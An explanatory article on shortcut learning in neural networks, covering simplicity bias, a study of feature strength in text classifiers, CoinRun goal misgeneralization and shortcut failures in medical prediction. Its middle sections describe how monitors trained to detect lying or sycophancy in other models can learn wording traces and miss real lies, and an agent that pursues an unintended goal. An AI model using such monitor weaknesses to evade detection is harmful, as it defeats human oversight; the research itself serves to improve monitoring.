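Networks often learn the simpler cue, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested the strength of this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Each of their examples was a list of 50 numbers with one of two labels. One number was a simple cue, positive for one label and negative for the other. In 10% of examples it was close to zero and carried no information, so a rule that used it alone was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands with alternating labels, so a rule that used it needed six boundaries instead of one.

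Small networks trained without the simple cue learned the complicated ones and scored 100% on new examples. The same networks scored 94–95% when trained with the simple cue included. Scrambling that cue then reduced their accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, while changing the 49 perfect but complicated cues had no effect. This shortcut reduced accuracy even on new data from the same source, whereas the colour rule was at least the best rule for its training distribution.

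Shah and colleagues' simplest case, which has three bands, suggests a reason. The middle band has one label and the two outer bands have the other, so a higher value doesn't favour either label on average. A network that starts with small random weights therefore gets little signal from the banded cue at first, while its weight on the simple cue grows immediately. Once the network has removed most of its error using the simple cue, little is left to drive further learning, much as the noise blocked learning about the light in Kamin's rats. In the 50-number experiment, the networks probably memorised the remaining examples, since they scored 98–100% on the training data.

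Shah and colleagues also stacked handwritten digits on photographs of cars and trucks, as in Murali and colleagues' dominoes. Four standard networks did not use the photographs, although a network trained on the photographs alone scored 95.4%. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such evidence comes from partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

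A cue can be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity, which is its reliability in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, and the colour of each was evidence about the label. The square's colour predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. When the circle was equally reliable, a standard image network relied on it more when it was larger. With the circle's availability set to four times the square's, the network over-relied on the circle even when the circle was less reliable. Over-reliance here means relying on a cue more than the statistically best classifier does, and that classifier also gives a weaker cue some weight.

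This may help explain why image classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the animal does. On Waterbirds, the researchers made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour. The network then classified more birds correctly when the background was misleading.

Hermann and colleagues also derive how predictivity and availability trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the strength of the cue's signal and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average value and the boundary between the labels. A 90% reliable cue has μ = 1.28 and an 85% reliable one has μ = 1.04, so the less reliable cue has more influence once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation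 relies on several approximations and shows only which cue the network prefers, not how strongly.

Linear models showed little of this bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, even though a linear model can follow the same arithmetic as the tone and the light. The two cues in those experiments sometimes disagreed, so the data contained enough information to determine how much weight each should get. When two cues never disagree, many weightings fit the data equally well, and the strength of each signal affects which weighting training reaches.

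### Feature strength in text

In 2026, a researcher extended this kind of comparison to written text, using 37 features that a passage either has or lacks, including language, code, emotional tone, lying and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim). For each of 663 pairs of features, the researcher trained a classifier on passages where the two always agreed and tested it on passages where they disagreed. For example, a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose would be tested on Spanish prose and English code. The researcher ran each pair with the correlation in both directions, giving 1,326 comparisons.

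The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two ways. Fine-tuning changed all the model's weights so that it answered with the right category. Probing left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the passage.

The outcome of a contest was the classifier's average log-odds for following feature A instead of feature B. The researcher found that one number per feature, its strength *s*, was enough to predict most outcomes:

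log-odds for A over B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

Chess ratings work the same way, since the expected result of a game depends on the difference between the two players' ratings. With invented strengths of 12 for language and 4 for code, the difference of 8 would give odds of about 3,000 to 1 that the classifier follows language.

To test the scores, the researcher fitted them to all the pairs except one and then predicted the pair left out.

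| | Fine-tuning | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly in pairs left out | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Triples in which A beat C, given that A beat B and B beat C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average gain in log-odds for a losing feature made more intense | 3.7 | 0.22 |

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (such as writing "3" for "e"), which affect nearly every word. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. In one test, the researcher gave a classifier emotional passages that were false and unemotional passages that were true, then an unemotional passage in which every sentence was absurdly false, including a claim that engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier grouped this passage with the unemotional, true ones at odds of about 270 to 1.

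Which cue a model learns matters for monitors, which are classifiers that developers train to detect bad behaviour in other models. Natural examples of a model lying are scarce, so a developer might produce them with a procedure that also leaves traces in the wording. If those traces are a stronger cue than the lying itself, the monitor learns the traces. It then does well on test examples from the same procedure but misses lies in ordinary use. Similarly, if every example of sycophancy involves a user looking for reassurance, the monitor may learn to recognise such users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

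Fine-tuned classifiers usually relied more on the intended feature when the prompt told the model to classify by it and ignore everything else. Probes hardly changed, even when the instruction came before the passage. The instruction seems to change how the model answers without much changing how it represents the passage.

A little algebra shows why this matters for a probe. Let **d**(A) be the average change in the activations when feature A is present, and **d**(B) the same for feature B. A probe trained on passages where the two agree points roughly in the direction **d**(A) + **d**(B). For a passage with A but not B, its score relative to the midpoint is

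½ (**d**(A) − **d**(B)) · (**d**(A) + **d**(B)) = ½ (|**d**(A)|² − |**d**(B)|²)

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more. Naming a feature won't make the probe switch to it unless naming also increases that feature's effect on the activations. The calculation assumes that the two features' effects add up, which is only roughly true, but the measured strengths for probes did closely follow the size of the changes in activations.

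Adding examples in which the cues disagree also helps. The effect depended on the number of such examples rather than their share of the training set. In another test, the researcher added one of the two missing combinations, such as Spanish prose, labelled by the weaker feature. In 69% of cases, the classifier then also classified the other missing combination correctly. This failed when the stronger feature led by more than about 12.7 in log-odds, and most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

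The ranking has exceptions. The fine-tuned model learned mood when trained to distinguish happy, confident passages from sad, hesitant ones, but it learned confidence when trained to distinguish happy, hesitant passages from sad, confident ones. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs used neither and gave nearly every passage the same answer. In a 27-billion-parameter model, harmfulness competed considerably better with other features during fine-tuning, while the other safety-related features improved less.

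These results are preliminary. A researcher designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work, including writing and checking the passages, and the researcher did not review the code in detail. The researcher gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The researcher's biggest stated worry is the quality of the generated passages, because subtle or mislabelled lies would make lying look like a weaker cue than it is.

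A cue that could mislead one model may have no effect on another. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "never" often goes with contradiction. It used a language model to propose cues and kept those that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. It then rewrote examples to remove a cue while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained differently, relied on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by cues for contradiction that BERT used. The 2026 ranking transferred fairly well between models, but its cues agreed perfectly in training, whereas MultiNLI contains many examples of "never" without a contradiction, and a model that can learn from those exceptions need not follow the stronger cue.

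### When a shortcut helps a model learn the rule

Shah and colleagues' networks learned the simple cue and never learned the better ones. But in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that learning a shortcut can also make a network more likely to learn the true rule. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in chat models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. For 3, 8, 15, 6 and 11, the sum (43) and the largest number (15) are both odd, so the shortcut gives the correct label. It fails for 3, 8, 14, 6 and 10, where the sum (41) is odd but the largest number (14) is even.

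The sum always gives the right label, so the data determine the best rule. But the rule is hard to discover, because increasing any one number by 1 reverses the label, and knowing only four of the five numbers gives no information about it. Chou and Hoang varied how often the shortcut was right in training and ran each network 30 times from different random starting points. A run counted as a success if the network at any point correctly labelled all 2,048 examples in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong.

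| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

An attention head is a part of a layer that combines information from different positions in the list. The two-layer, two-head network never learned the true rule when the shortcut was right in 50% of examples, which is no better than a coin toss, but it learned the rule in 77% of runs when the shortcut was right in 90% of examples. For the one-layer, one-head network, raising the shortcut's accuracy from 50% to 90% reduced the success rate from 33% to 0%.

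Chou and Hoang call their proposed mechanism shortcut saturation. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut and gets most examples right. Those examples then produce small gradients and do little to change the network. The network still gets the examples where the shortcut fails wrong, so they keep producing large gradients. A two-layer network can then learn the true rule in its second layer while the first keeps the shortcut, but a one-layer network may not have room for both. With balanced data, the shortcut never forms, so this difference in gradients never develops.

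Suppose the network knows only the shortcut and gives its answer 90% confidence. With the usual loss, the push from each example is proportional to the probability given to the wrong answer, which is 0.1 when the shortcut is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. Each exception therefore pushes nine times as hard. But there are nine times as many examples that fit the shortcut, so the total pushes are equal:

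0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9

The one-layer networks seem to have got stuck at this balance. At the end of training, the one-head version had a gradient ratio of 8.8, and the gradients from the two groups pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The two-layer, two-head network had an average ratio of 16.8, which the number of examples alone can't explain. The large gradient from each exception may be part of how a network stops relying on the shortcut, but it isn't a full explanation.

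The evidence for the mechanism is correlational, because Chou and Hoang did not change the gradients directly to see whether that would produce or prevent success. Among two-layer, two-head networks trained with a 90% shortcut, gradients from the two groups were no longer opposed at the end of training in the networks that succeeded, but were still opposed in those that failed. The average attention weight on the largest number was also lower in the successful networks (0.22 compared with 0.62). But in the balanced setting, the opposition disappeared in 28 of 30 runs and none succeeded.

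A simpler explanation is that learning the shortcut teaches the network to represent whether a number is odd or even, which it also needs for the sum in the true rule. The measurements fit this. The two-layer, two-head network's encoding of odd and even scored 0.80 out of a maximum of 0.87 when the 90% shortcut was at its strongest, compared with 0.29 in balanced training. Testing a shortcut unrelated to odd and even, such as a marker before the list, would help to separate the two explanations.

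The definition of success behind the 77% is also lenient, because it counts runs that learned the rule and later lost it. Some runs did this at the original weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's weights small. When Chou and Hoang increased the weight decay, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score, but 15 of those later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

Other versions of the task narrow the claim further. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network learned the rule in all ten runs even with balanced data. In a harder version, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder after dividing the largest number by 3. The one-layer, one-head network did best on this version, succeeding in 50% of runs, while no two-layer network exceeded 27%. So balanced data may be a poor choice when a network can't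 start learning a difficult rule without the shortcut, but on Waterbirds, balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy considerably. The arithmetic task was also artificial and its networks were tiny, so the result doesn't justify abandoning balancing, though it is a reason to test it on a new problem.

### The CoinRun agent

Two agreeing cues can also make an agent's intended goal ambiguous. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin gave a reward, but "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently,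 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The developers had specified the reward correctly, so there was no mistake in it to fix. Going right did no harm while the coin stayed at the end. But a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, because it can reach bad outcomes that the incompetent one could not.

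The wall was a third cue. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The actor had learned to move right, a different shortcut from the critic's, even though the two were trained together.

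A maze experiment showed a similar preference between visual cues. The agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow colour rather than shape.

Counting only the coins collected can make such an agent look better than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a normally trained agent collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. It took coins on its way to the right and didn't seek them out.

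A small amount of variation in training can be enough to fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on the test levels. That would be 2,000 counterexamples in a training set of 100,000 levels, the size used in *CoinRun*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. But small variations were not enough in Langosco and colleagues' maze, where the agent searched for cheese placed in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a cue until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

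*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare counterexamples can fail. Suppose the reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels. An agent that always goes right loses at most 0.02 in average reward. If training stops at any agent within 0.03 of the best possible average, it may stop at this one. Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% shows that this need not happen, but the average reward doesn't rule it out.

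One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could get, is greatest. For an agent that ignores the coin, those are the levels where the coin is elsewhere, so training shifts towards them until the agent learns to collect the coin. If this works perfectly, an agent whose regret on its worst levels is within 0.03 of the minimum will be within 0.03 of the best possible reward on any mix of levels. In tests with grid mazes, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

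This method requires a way to generate levels where the two goals conflict, and a correct reward in those levels, but the developer doesn't need to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. A game designer can easily move a coin, but a developer who wants a monitor for lying must first find or create lies that lack the traces found with the other lies.

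## Hospital markers, chest drains and asthma in medical prediction

Medical data also carry traces of how they were produced. A chest X-ray can reveal which scanner took it, which department ordered it and how doctors had already treated the patient. Each of these can help predict disease, but a model that relies on any of them may fail at a new hospital, or when doctors in the same hospital use it for a different purpose.

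### Pneumonia detectors that recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (112,120 images), Mount Sinai Hospital (42,396) and a network of Indiana hospitals (3,807). They trained neural networks on images from the first two hospitals and tested them on images from all three sources. No patient from the first two hospitals appeared in both the training and the test images.

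They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Mount Sinai | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
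| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both networks trained on a single hospital's images did worse at the other hospital than at their own, though neither did significantly worse in Indiana. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately.

The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of about 0.86, because the AUC of a rule with only two scores is the average of the 91% and 80% shares. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the test images and got 0.861.

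A network that recognises the hospital and adjusts its score can estimate risk across both hospitals more accurately, as long as the pneumonia rate at each stays the same. If a certain shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five, the rates above give a patient with that shadow a 72% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 6% chance at NIH. But the hospital cue is the same for every patient in one hospital, so it can't help a doctor there decide which of them has pneumonia.

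A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source. These results don't show that the pneumonia detectors used this information. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the proportion of those cases from each hospital changed.

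| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks scored on the hospitals they had trained on and the worse they scored in Indiana. The improvement on the training hospitals is strong evidence of a shortcut. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because the images from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. So pooling hospitals didn't clearly damage the detector, but it made the score of 0.931 on the training hospitals a very misleading estimate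 of how well the detector recognized pneumonia from the lungs.

Part of the difference between the hospitals also came from labelling. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the labels at the other hospitals included such cases less readily. A network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai had therefore partly learned where a mention of possible pneumonia was more likely to be labelled as pneumonia.

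Failures of this kind are one argument for training on local patients. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) makes this argument for systems that screen former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis. Local training should reduce the mismatch between populations, but a model can still learn shortcuts from a single hospital's data. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the scanner as a cue to the disease.

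### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the space around it. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The drain is a spurious feature, and it is also indirectly anti-causal, because the collapse leads a doctor to insert it.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the same NIH images. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain. He then recorded which test X-rays showed a drain.

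| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87, which matched the published results for this kind of network and gave no hint of the problem. (If all the comparisons had used the same X-rays without a pneumothorax, the overall figure would have been about 0.91, so the comparison groups presumably differed.)

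How useful this network is depends on the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 50% of those without. A researcher collecting old X-rays of collapsed lungs might run it on an archive with 1,000 cases, 800 of them with drains. It would find 760 of those and 100 of the others, or 86% in all, which may be good enough. If an emergency department ran the same detector on new arrivals, who don't have drains yet, it would miss half of the collapsed lungs.

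The emergency patients are the ones who need the detector. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. If a patient has a chest drain, their doctor also already knows about the collapsed lung.

The new arrivals are technically a different population from the archive, but that difference comes from the detector's purpose and would exist in every hospital. Testing the network on the archives of ten other hospitals might not reveal the problem, because doctors there also treat collapsed lungs with drains, so their archives would contain the same cue. Zech and colleagues warn that a model can generalise well by relying on common medical practice and still be of little use to doctors.

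Worst-group accuracy would expose the shortcut, but only after someone had labelled the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find the weak group automatically by clustering the pneumothorax cases according to the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in the cluster with the most errors and 84% in the cluster with the fewest, a difference that a person looking through them would easily notice. The method was less successful on X-rays of bones and joints, where the clusters barely separated the groups that mattered.

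### The asthma rule

A model can also learn a pattern that is dangerous to act on even though it holds in the right population and answers the question its developers set. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Their records covered 14,199 people admitted to 78 American hospitals, and each method could use up to 46 variables, including asthma. They hoped to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home.

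*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned simple if-then rules, and whose rules predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate below the average.

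An example with invented numbers shows how the rule can predict accurately but cause harm when used to guide treatment. A group of hospitals treats 10,000 pneumonia patients. The 1,000 with asthma all go to intensive care, and the rest go to ordinary wards.

| Patients (invented figures) | Number | Death rate under current care | Deaths under current care | Death rate if treated at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
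| With asthma | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 20% |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | 11% | 990 | 12% |

A model trained on the hospitals' records forecasts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 11% for the others. If care stays the same, it will correctly forecast 1,040 deaths among the next 10,000 patients. An insurer could use the model unchanged, and *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) makes the same point about the real model.

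Now suppose the hospitals want to free some beds, and send home the 1,000 patients with the lowest forecast risk. Those are the patients with asthma, and 200 of them die instead of 50. Sending home 1,000 patients without asthma would have cost about 10 extra lives instead of 150. The forecast and the decision depend on different quantities:

forecast risk = P(death | asthma, current care) = 5%

harm of sending home = P(death | asthma, home) − P(death | asthma, current care) = 20% − 5% = 15 points

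More records from the same hospitals would improve the estimate of the first quantity but not the second, because none of their patients with asthma went home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged this problem in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), which used the same real records. Their data contained only hospital patients, so they had to assume that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would do no worse at home. They planned to check this assumption on data that included people treated at home.

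Penalizing missed deaths more heavily doesn't solve this. Ambrosino and colleagues penalized their program up to 80 times as heavily for predicting low risk for a patient who then died as for predicting high risk for a survivor. At a ratio of 30, the program called 35% of the test patients low-risk, and only 1% of those died, which was the level their doctors wanted. Its accuracy was just 45% because it called most survivors high-risk, but that was a sensible tradeoff for avoiding the worse error. However, the 1% was a death rate among patients treated in hospital, so even a very strict threshold would have let through any group whose low death rate came from intensive care.

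Asthma isn't really a spurious feature here by the causal definition, because it affects a patient's chance of dying. It does so directly by making breathing harder and indirectly by prompting more intensive care. In these records, the direct effect was outweighed by the indirect one, which sending patients home would remove. A method that discarded every feature without a causal effect on the outcome would therefore have kept asthma.

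The explanation of why asthma patients did well is based on expert judgement. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, Caruana recalls that the project's doctors thought the rule was "probably" a true pattern and that most of these patients were probably admitted at once. Caruana (2017), in a set of slides, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. That would matter when deciding whether to admit a patient, because someone who arrives with milder pneumonia may be at less risk at home. Without knowing how much each explanation contributes, it is reasonable to assume the more dangerous one.

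The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. The rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too, and nobody could inspect them for similar patterns. They chose logistic regression instead, which gives each feature a visible weight. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could change that weight.

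Caruana and colleagues later returned to the same records with a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, and every curve could be inspected. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, possibly because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete or redraw such a curve. But deleting it doesn't reveal the true risk at home, and the model may partly recover the pattern from other features, such as wheezing.

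Retraining wouldn't permanently fix the problem either. In the invented example, the records after the change would show a 20% death rate for asthma, and a new model would classify those patients as high-risk. The hospitals would admit them again, their death rate would fall, and the next model could relearn the original rule.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

In the asthma example, the harm would make the model look inaccurate, because 20% of patients would die where it predicted 5%. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can cause harm and still appear as accurate as before, or more accurate.

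Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. A model trained on its records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most. These patients now die even sooner, so the model's prediction that they die sooner remains correct.

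With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones.

| Alive after six months (invented figures) | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

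van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. One yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups. In the past, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The model's predictions then lead them to treat one group and not the other, while the mix of patients stays the same. A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC doesn't fall after people start using it, and harmful if either group does worse than under the old policy. If the treatment helps both groups, or at least one of them without hurting the other, the possibilities are:

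| Patients the model selects for treatment | Earlier practice | AUC after deployment | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Rises | Harmful |
| Those with the best predicted outcome | Treat no one | Rises | Beneficial |
| Those at highest risk | Treat everyone | Falls | Harmful |
| Those at highest risk | Treat no one | Falls | Beneficial |

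The asthma example belongs in the third row if hospital admission counts as the treatment. The fourth row covers the opposite mistake, in which a hospital might withdraw a helpful model because its AUC fell. The AUC falls because the model directs a good new treatment to high-risk patients, which prevents many of the deaths it predicted. The change in AUC alone doesn't show whether patients benefited. In this setting, harm depends on whether the model takes an effective treatment away from people or gives it to them.

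Calibration is a better guide. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them would survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if no patient's treatment changes, or if the changes don't affect outcomes. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is therefore useless for deciding who gets treatment.

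This suggests checking whether patients do better or worse than predicted, because the old predictions describe what would have happened under the old policy. If patients do worse, the new policy may be harming them. But other things change in a hospital over time, and van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that before-and-after comparisons can mislead. They recommend giving randomly chosen doctors or clinics access to the model and comparing the outcomes of all their patients with those of patients seen by the rest. They also suggest building models that predict each patient's outcome under each treatment, which is the information needed to choose a treatment.

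The proofs cover one feature, one threshold and a past policy that was the same for everyone, conditions that few real hospitals meet. In simulations, though, harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and in some the increase was more than 0.1. The danger also doesn't require a shortcut, since tumour growth rate is a legitimate medical variable.

### Age, sex and race in medical images

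Networks can infer a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and they infer race far better than radiologists can. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether networks trained to detect disease use this information as a shortcut. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. They then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

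Their main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the network misses disease. With ordinary training, the gap reached 30 points between age groups. They also used probes to measure how much demographic information a network's internal features held, and networks that held more tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks trained to identify X-rays with no abnormality, and 0.59 for sex in those trained to detect a collapsed lung. This is good evidence of a shortcut but not proof, because a network can hold information without using it.

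Within the Boston data, correcting the problem worked well. Some methods, including the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gave more weight to neglected groups. Others trained the network against a second model that predicted the patient's group from the network's features, so that the network learned features that didn't reveal the group. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best corrected networks nearly closed this gap while keeping about the same overall AUC.

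The correction didn't carry over reliably to other hospitals, although overall accuracy did. For fluid around the lungs, networks that were fairer between age groups in Boston were also fairer elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, networks that were fairer between groups defined by both sex and race in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, with a correlation of −0.50. The correlation was negative in five of the sixteen combinations of disease and attribute, and weakly positive in another three.

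Moving a model to a new hospital can affect groups unequally. A network trained on X-rays from Stanford was about equally likely to label sick men and sick women healthy. When Yang and colleagues tested it on data from Boston, the rate of this error rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. Removing a demographic shortcut at one hospital does not address such differences at another.

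A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing the new hospital's data. Across 42 combinations of test dataset, disease and patient attribute, choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller error gaps between groups at new sites than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original site. This makes sense if a network can balance its errors across groups at the original site while still using group membership as a shortcut, since that balance depends on local disease rates.

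Some apparent performance gaps between demographic groups are caused by other features. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that chest drains were more common in one sex than the other in two large X-ray collections. In one collection, a network's ability to detect collapsed lungs differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the drains. They conclude that the drain shortcut causes much of the gap. Some difference may remain, but a developer who had only removed information about sex from this network would probably have corrected the wrong thing.

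### Evidence on newer medical models

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. Medical versions learn from images together with written reports, and can look for diseases they weren't individually trained to detect. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a leading medical foundation model on five collections of chest X-rays from different countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, especially Black women. It also held much more demographic information than radiologists could read from the same images.

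The most useful part is the comparison with certified radiologists, whose gaps between groups were consistently smaller. If one group had diseases that were harder to see, the radiologists should have missed more of that group's diseases too. The comparison doesn't rule out cases that are hard only for the model, such as collapsed lungs without a drain.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for the mix of cases more carefully. It tests every demographic group on the same combination of findings and labels, so that a group can't score worse just because it has more of a difficult disease. The models tested include general-purpose ones and ones adapted to medicine. The main failure it reports is that models do very badly on particular findings even though their average accuracy looks good. To check that faulty labels weren't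 the cause, the researchers repeated the main test on X-rays where a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

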